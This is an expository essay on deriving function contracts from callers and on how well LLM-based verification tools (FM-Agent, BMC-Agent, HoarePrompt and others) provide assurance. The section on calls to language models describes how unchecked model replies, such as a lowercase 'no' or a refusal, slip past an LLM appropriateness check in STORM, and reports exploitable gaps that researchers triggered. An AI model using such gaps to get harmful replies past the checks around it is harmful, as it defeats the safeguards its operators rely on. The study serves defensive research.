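Developers can publish the derived precondition as a requirement for outside callers, check it at runtime, or verify the function for every input. Which of these is possible depends on the function.

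| Function | Duty to publish | Can the function check it? | Does a proof for every input succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| divide(x, y) | y is above 0 | Yes, it can test y and return an error | Yes, once the function includes that test |
| read_u32(p) | p points to four readable bytes | No, an address doesn't show how much memory follows it | No |
| parse_packet(buf, len) | buf holds at least len bytes | No, for the same reason | Only if the proof assumes that len is honest |

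Documenting the caller's duty takes the least work of the options and follows Meyer's division of labour. It works if outside developers read the documentation and have no reason to break the rules. These conditions are often realistic for a C library, which shares memory with the program that uses it. A malicious program could read that memory without calling read_u32, so the greater danger is a benign program that passes on an attacker's data, which can break any rule the program doesn't check.

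An operating system can't rely on its callers to meet their published duties, because the calling programs may be hostile. Engler and colleagues found two Linux drivers that were exposed to such programs because they used addresses without checking them. The operating system has to check its inputs at run time, and the data it checks must be the data it later uses. If a hostile program can change the data after the check, the operating system has to copy the data first, then check and use the copy.

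Run-time checks take time, and someone must decide what happens when one fails. They may also require a different interface. If read_u32 received the number of remaining bytes as a second argument, it could avoid reading past the end, but it would repeat the check for every number in a packet. It usually takes less time to check once where the data enters the program and let the internal functions rely on that check.

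Verifying a function for every input gives the strongest assurance, but a function that fails on some inputs must first be changed to handle them. In practice, developers add run-time checks and then prove that the checks are sufficient. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem come close to covering every input, since they allow any data below the size limit and assume only what the fuzz test sets up, such as a correct length.

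Where untrusted data enters a program, having both a check and a proof seems worth the effort. For a helper like read_u32, it may be enough to stop exporting it. In C, declaring a function "static" makes it private to its file. In the example by Sun and colleagues, decode_header is static and read_u32 isn't. Once a function is private, a tool is much more likely to find all its callers, and the derived precondition can be complete. A tool can't make this decision alone, because it can't determine whether the developer meant outsiders to use the function.

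### A login function that logs the password

Even when a tool can read every caller, the callers may not mention everything that matters. Consider a function that checks a password:

```
login(name, password):
    ok := password_is_correct(name, password)
    write_to_log(name, password)
    return ok
```

A typical caller of a login function opens the user's account if the function returns true and shows an error message if it returns false. From this, a tool can derive that the function must return true when the password is correct and false otherwise. A function that does this but also writes every password to a file that many employees may be able to read still satisfies every expectation derived from how callers use its result.

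One possible remedy is a default rule that a function may change only what its contract mentions. Contract languages often have a clause for this. Under the rule, login fails its check because the derived contract doesn't mention the log, but so does every function that writes a harmless log entry or caches a result. Someone then has to list the permitted side effects, and once login may write to the log, the rule no longer stops it from writing the password there.

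Secrecy is also hard to express as a postcondition because it involves comparing runs. If the log reveals nothing about passwords, two failed logins for the same account, one with the wrong password "apple" and the other with "melon", should add the same entry apart from the time. The postcondition "the log does not contain the password" is weaker, since login could satisfy it by writing the password backwards. A contract could specify the whole log entry instead, but the callers don't show what the entry should be.

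A function's callers may reveal little about what it must do. For example, a messaging app encrypts a message, sends it and decrypts it on the other phone. The app's code only needs decryption to recover the original message. Encryption and decryption functions that return their input unchanged would meet this need, and the app would appear to work while sending messages unencrypted.

Requirements for secrecy therefore usually come from people who have thought about attackers. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and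 processor model that people have to trust, which is a lot to review but only about 1/250 the length of the proofs.

Running time can also leak secrets. Suppose a function compares an eight-letter code with the correct one and stops at the first wrong letter. An attacker who can measure small differences in time can find the letters one by one, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 attempts. Without those differences, there are about 209 billion codes to try. The function's callers get the same "yes" or "no" whether or not it stops early.

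Callers sometimes hint at time and resource requirements. The caller that gives net_ping a limit of 5 milliseconds clearly expects an answer soon, and a function that runs once for each of a million database rows should probably be fast. But these hints rarely include a number that a checker could use, and a caller that just waits for the result gives no hint.

### Evidence from calls to language models

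A study of a related kind of call shows how incomplete the requirements in calling code can be. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agentic systems, programs that leave some decisions to a language model. They found 496 places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. No code determines the model's reply, so the surrounding program has to enforce whatever it needs.

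One of these programs, STORM, uses a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". If the model answers "no" in lower case, or refuses to answer, STORM approves the topic. A tool that derived a contract from the code following the call might infer that any reply is acceptable, because the program continues normally whatever the reply is.

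Weng and colleagues needed a way to find requirements that the code doesn't enforce, since "a missing check leaves no trace in the code". They used language model agents with access to different information. One read the code around each call and described the call's purpose, without copying the existing checks. Another saw only this description and worked out what the program should require. A third saw only the code and listed what the program does enforce. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments in total.

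The agents derived 2,699 expected constraints, and the programs did not fully enforce 63% of them, counting those enforced only in some cases or too weakly. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole contract. Finding checks in a caller is therefore poor evidence that they cover everything the caller needs.

The 63% doesn't apply directly to ordinary function calls, because a caller often has good reason not to check the result when it relies on the function to meet its contract. The figure also depends on what the agents and reviewers considered necessary, and many of the gaps may be harmless. Of 1,697 unmet constraints, the researchers found 114 that could let a harmful reply take effect. They grouped these into 60 distinct problems and triggered 38 of them, and adding the missing check stopped all 38.

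The study is also somewhat encouraging for caller-derived contracts. The first agent learned each call's purpose from the calling code, including how the program uses the reply. From that purpose, another agent could consider what might go wrong and identify requirements that the code didn't enforce. A model that reads the callers of login might likewise add a clause that the function must not reveal the password. But that clause would come from the model's general knowledge of security, and another model might leave it out.

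## Do checks on single functions add up to assurance for the program?

Leaving aside the requirements that never appear in any caller, if a tool has written a contract for every function and approved every body, then by Hoare's rule for calls the program should meet the contract of its entry function. This holds only if the contracts fit together. A tool that checks one function at a time can miss a mismatch between contracts and approve every function in a program that fails.

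### What has to hold at each call

The earlier caller passes x = n − 1 to f, sets y to r + 5 and must finish with y > 10. Its own check relies on the expectation {x ≥ 0} f {r > 5}. But the tool checks the body of f against f's contract, which may differ from that expectation, for instance because the contract merges the needs of several callers.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
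| The caller's expectation follows from f's contract | The contract requires only a positive result. An f that always returns 1 passes, and the caller finishes with y = 6 |
| Each call meets the precondition in f's contract | The contract covers only x ≥ 1. Nobody checks f(0), which the caller needs when n = 1 |
| Each check is sound | The checker wrongly approves a body that returns x² − 6, and the caller finishes with y = −1 when n = 1 |

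In the first two rows, every check gives the right answer about its own function and the program can still be wrong.

Sun and colleagues add further conditions for BMC-Agent, their solver-based tool. The stub that replaces a function must cover all of the function's effects, including any changes to shared data. Suppose read_u32 kept a shared position in the packet and moved it forward by four bytes at each call. A stub that returned an arbitrary number but left the position unchanged would let a caller read twice from a four-byte packet, because the solver's model would still have four unread bytes before the second call. The check of a function must also cover every run that its callers can cause, and a low loop bound may prevent this.

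The two tools leave these conditions to different judges.

| Condition | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation follows from contract | A language model merges the expectations into a contract | The caller's check uses the callee's contract directly |
| Call meets precondition | A model works out what holds before the call | A solver checks the precondition at the call |
| Body meets contract | A model judges most cases, and a solver helps with precise ones | A solver checks the body within the chosen bounds |

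FM-Agent is weak on the first row because Ding and colleagues check each caller on the assumption that its callees meet that caller's expectations, but check each callee against the merged contract. They describe no separate step that compares the merged contract with each caller's expectations, so the link between the two checks depends on how well the model merged those expectations.

A function may not do what its caller needs even if the caller's expectation and the function's contract use the same words. Suppose both say that the function will "return the items in order". The caller's search works only if the items are in ascending order, but the function returns them in the order they arrived. A model checking each function separately could reasonably approve both, because "in order" can mean either.

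BMC-Agent also relies on a model's judgement, though less directly. Sun and colleagues reran it on 47 VibeOS functions that contained 11 bugs it had found earlier. Its realism audit, in which a model helps decide whether a counterexample could really occur, also helps the tool decide which contracts to repair. Without the audit, the tool found only one of the 11 bugs. It found two when fixed solver settings replaced the ones a model chose. The test used only bugs found by the full version, so it would not have counted any new bugs that the reduced versions found.

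### How small errors accumulate

Claude Code correctly predicted 438 of 444 results (98.6%) in a small experiment that Ding and colleagues use to support FM-Agent's reasoning. The experiment used three random inputs for each function from VerusBench, a set of Rust programs. Nearly all of the functions contained loops.

A proof needs many steps, and a single wrong one can spoil it. If each step were right 98.6% of the time and the steps failed independently, the chances would fall like this:

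| Steps | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 4,957, one for each function in Claude's C Compiler | Practically zero, with about 67 errors expected |

These figures are only an illustration, because the experiment tested concrete inputs and a proof has to cover every possible input. Predicting that divide(17, 5) gives 3 with remainder 2 takes a few subtractions, but showing that the remainder is always below y takes an argument about every possible x and y, including values that a random test would rarely choose. The functions were also small. VerusBench programs average 52 lines, including proofs and specifications (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025, *VeruSAGE-Bench*).

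Six errors are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate of 0.5%, which would give about a 78% chance of getting 50 steps right, or with a rate of 3%, which would give about a 22% chance. Because each function had three inputs, the six errors could involve anywhere from two to six functions.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a few difficult functions cause most of them, long chains of reasoning that avoid those functions are more reliable than the table shows. But FM-Agent uses the condition from one step as the starting point for the next, so an early mistake can cause several later ones. Some mistakes are harmless, since a slightly inaccurate condition may still lead to the right verdict.

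Still, assurance for a whole program requires a very low error rate. Under the same assumptions, a 95% chance of getting all 4,957 steps right would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, but a model can get much better at finding bugs and still be far from that rate. A sound solver doesn't have this problem, because combining more of its answers doesn't make the result less reliable.

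### Plain-English triples on programs with known answers

A better test of English reasoning uses programs already labelled as correct or faulty. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a tool that, like FM-Agent, writes Hoare triples in plain English. In one example, the code takes a full name and keeps only the part before the first space, and the result is described as a first name. Most readers would accept this, but it is false for Kim Min-ji, whose family name comes first.

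HoarePrompt works forwards through a program and has a model describe what must be true at each point. For a loop, the model first describes three passes, then uses them as examples to describe the loop as a whole. The tool adds the main descriptions to the code as comments, and the model decides whether the program does what the written task requires.

The descriptions can help a lot. In one program, a line that should have updated the best result on every pass of a loop had the wrong indentation, so it ran only once, after the loop. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the error in 35% of its attempts without the descriptions and in 85% with them.

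The main test was harder. It used 645 solutions to programming contest problems, about half of them wrong. Many of the wrong ones came from contestants who submitted a correct solution right afterwards, so the mistakes were often subtle. These are the results for the same model:

| Method | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | Average accuracy on the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
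| Direct question | 62% | 23% | 58% |
| Question with an instruction to think step by step | 29% | 53% | 59% |
| HoarePrompt | 33% | 41% | 63% |
| Tests written by the model | 95% | 1% | 52% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last column. HoarePrompt did best overall, but it still accepted two in five faulty programs and used about 60 times as many tokens as the step-by-step question. The Qwen2.5 models are old and fairly small, so these rates don't apply to current models. But they do show that a model can predict single outputs well and still be poor at deciding whether a program is right for every input.

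Unlike the work above, *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* tests whether English contracts work across several functions, for memory errors and number overflows. The researchers ran NLForge, their tool that summarises callees in English, on 2,786 tasks with known answers from a verification competition. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, NLForge missed four of the 1,266 violations but reported violations in 354 of the 1,520 safe cases (23%). (One sentence in the paper defines a "positive" the other way round, but the paper's scoring and discussion fit this reading.) CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, gave no wrong answers but left 247 tasks undecided.

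Four misses in 1,266 is much better than one might expect from the table of accumulating errors. But the tasks were favourable, because about two-thirds came from a collection of synthetic programs that repeat common bug patterns, and the requirement was always known in advance.

The researchers also compared using the summaries with giving the model the whole program. On programs with lists and other data structures, summaries cut the number of violations Claude missed from 13 to 6 but raised its false alarms from 110 to 206. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed more violations with summaries, 65 instead of 26. On control-flow tasks, many of them taken from real programs, both models missed fewer violations with summaries. The researchers warn that an error in a summary can grow as it passes from function to function, which may explain the mixed results.

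### What happens with formal contracts

A conventional verifier uses the same formal contract for both sides of a call, so if two functions don't fit together, a proof fails.

Weak contracts become very visible when a verifier has to use them to prove a whole program. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 programs with two to five functions each. A model has to write contracts that let the Dafny verifier prove the whole program. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time. On the 300 DafnyCOMP programs in which each function passes its result to the next, the best model succeeded on 2%, even with eight attempts per program, and most models stayed below 1%.

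In an example on the project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose*, one function adds up the digits of a number and passes the sum to a second function, which accepts only numbers that are at least 0. If the first function's contract doesn't state that the sum is at least 0, the proof fails at the second call, even though the code is correct. Problems of this general kind accounted for 353 of the 900 failures the researchers examined.

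A model that judged English contracts would probably fill this gap itself, since it's common knowledge that a sum of digits can't be negative, and so avoid a false alarm. But the same tendency may lead it to assume something false about the actual code, and no failed check would reveal the mistake.

The 2% figure probably understates what models could do at the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had helped make the benchmark by translating Python programs into verified Dafny, according to the preprint (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). It worked on small pieces, with up to ten rounds of feedback from the verifier, and succeeded with 564 of 1,200 programs. The 300 chained programs came from those successes. So a model could often write contracts that fit together if it learned where each proof had failed.

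In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) likewise gave models one attempt and no feedback. VeriFast verifies programs that manipulate memory through pointers, and it needs many hints about which parts of memory a function may use. Three models each worked on 303 C functions, with three versions of the intended behaviour for each function, and VeriFast verified 31.4% of the 2,727 results.

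| Functions | Share that verified |
|---|---|
| Behaviour described in English | 24.6% |
| Formal contracts | 29.5% |
| Formal contracts with extra details for the proof | 39.9% |
| Functions with loops, averaged over all three versions | 11.4% |

Fan and colleagues classed only 6% of the 1,652 errors they studied as logical mistakes, so most had little to do with misunderstanding the program. The rest were faulty syntax or missing steps that VeriFast needed, such as an instruction to expand a definition. More troublingly, when the behaviour was described in English, 114 of 909 results had a formal contract weaker than the description, compared with only two of 1,818 when the input was formal. With a weakened contract, the verifier may accept code that doesn't do what the description required.

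The models in that study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old. Yang and colleagues give a better idea of what a stronger model can do with good contracts and feedback. They took 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. In each task, the model had to prove one function while the verifier assumed the contracts of all the others, as in a compositional proof. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks. The original developers had used lemmas, or intermediate results, in 460 of them, and the model completed 87% of those tasks after the researchers removed the lemmas. On the hardest project, a controller for computer clusters, it completed 41% of the tasks whose lemmas had been removed.

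The proofs cost an average of $13.65 per task. At that price, proofs for a program with 4,957 functions would cost about $68,000, compared with roughly $750 for BMC-Agent's bounded checks. But experts had written the contracts, and each task came with an average of 498 lines of specification. These results suggest that strong models can now do much of the proving, and that agent-written code mainly lacks contracts.

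Some evidence suggests that models can infer usable formal contracts for small programs too. Sun and colleagues report that BMC-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five attempts per program, wrote annotations that let Frama-C verify 209 of 251 C programs. However, the benchmark supplied the properties to prove, and more than half the programs came from a collection designed to test loop invariants.

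### Two tools on the same operating system

Sun and colleagues also compared BMC-Agent with FM-Agent by running both on the VibeOS kernel. They reviewed the reports by hand and counted a bug only if they could find it in the code and reach it from the system's boundary.

| | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 120 | 43 |
| Confirmed bugs | 20 (17%) | 21 (49%) |
| Functions with confirmed bugs | 20 | 13 |
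| Numeric errors, such as overflow | 11 | 13 |
| Memory and pointer errors | 2 | 7 |
| Broken promises to callers or steps in the wrong order | 6 | 0 |
| Errors in handling data formats | 1 | 1 |

BMC-Agent's candidate bugs were much more likely to be real than FM-Agent's, but this doesn't establish that it is the better tool, because its own developers ran the test and judged the results. The tools also count bugs differently. FM-Agent reports at most one mismatch per function, while BMC-Agent reports each property that fails, so it can count several bugs in a single function.

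FM-Agent's candidates had also been filtered less. Sun and colleagues say the released version has no equivalent of their step for replaying a suspected bug. In the original evaluation, however, Ding and colleagues tried to trigger each suspected bug with a test, and they reported 23 confirmed bugs in VibeOS. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the bugs Ding and colleagues published.

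The two sets of FM-Agent results don't match exactly either. Ding and colleagues described a bug in the function net_ping, but that function isn't among the 20 in the later comparison. Either the new run didn't report it or the reviewers didn't count it, so such totals can vary with the run and with the rules for counting.

The kinds of bug found are more informative. FM-Agent found six broken promises and ordering errors, such as a sound driver that reports success after part of the playback fails, while BMC-Agent found none. A solver can detect an overflow without a description of the function's purpose, but it needs a suitable postcondition to detect a false report of success. FM-Agent's contracts evidently included some of these expectations, although the comparison can't show whether they came from callers, function names or comments.

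The published results for both tools were obtained with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Stronger models would probably write better contracts for both, and FM-Agent's verdicts should improve more than the other tool's because a model makes most of them.

### How many bugs remain?

A count of confirmed bugs doesn't show what share of the program's bugs were found. Finding 20 bugs is impressive if the program had 25 and much less so if it had 500.

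The overlap between the tools allows a very rough estimate of how many faulty functions both missed. Only four functions with confirmed bugs were found by both tools, so BMC-Agent found a fifth of FM-Agent's 20. If it also found a fifth of all the faulty functions in the kernel, its 13 would imply a total of 65. The two tools together found 29, so 36 would remain.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two catches are independent. These tools look for partly different bugs, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Bugs that neither tool can find make it too low. The two tools may also have found different bugs in the same function. The true number could easily be half or twice the estimate, but the small overlap suggests that each tool misses many bugs.

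Tests on programs with known bugs provide firmer evidence. Sun and colleagues tested BMC-Agent on 27 tasks from an Amazon library in C. It found all seven bugs and verified 18 of the 20 correct programs, with no false alarms. On the 29 faulty Linux driver tasks described earlier, it missed 11 of the errors but reported those tasks as undecided, never as safe. For someone who needs assurance, an undecided result is far better than wrong approval of a faulty program.

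BMC-Agent copied the full bodies of all called functions into its checks of the Amazon library. The results show that the solver works well, but not whether inferred contracts can safely replace those bodies. A direct test would use contracts for every call in programs with known bugs and count how often the tool approved every part of a faulty program.

### When a test confirms a false alarm

How reliably a test confirms or rules out a reported bug depends on how the tester decides what the right result is. A crash is usually clear evidence of a bug, but without a reference program, FM-Agent has to check other results against the contracts it inferred.

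The earlier typing error, y := r − 5, led the checker to report a bug in the correct f, because f(0) is 6 and the derived contract requires r > 15. A test that then runs the program gets 6, which violates the contract, so the test appears to confirm the bug. It does show that f(0) returns 6, but it provides no new evidence about whether 6 is wrong, because the expected result came from the same contract as the bug report.

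In HoarePrompt's results, the tests that the model wrote rejected 95% of the correct programs. A program failed if it disagreed with any one of its tests, and Bouras and colleagues attribute the rejections to wrong expected outputs. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If each of FM-Agent's ten attempts had an independent 5% chance of confirming a bug that isn't there, a false alarm would be confirmed 40% of the time.

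For this reason, FM-Agent's results for the C compiler and the database engines, where GCC and DuckDB can supply expected outputs, deserve more trust than the logic bugs it reports in VibeOS, which has no obvious reference program. Many of the VibeOS reports may well be right. A time limit of 5 milliseconds shouldn't make net_ping give up without trying, and a developer can see that without a formal contract. That judgement comes from the developer's own idea of what the function is for, so it is better evidence than comparing the code with the contract a second time.
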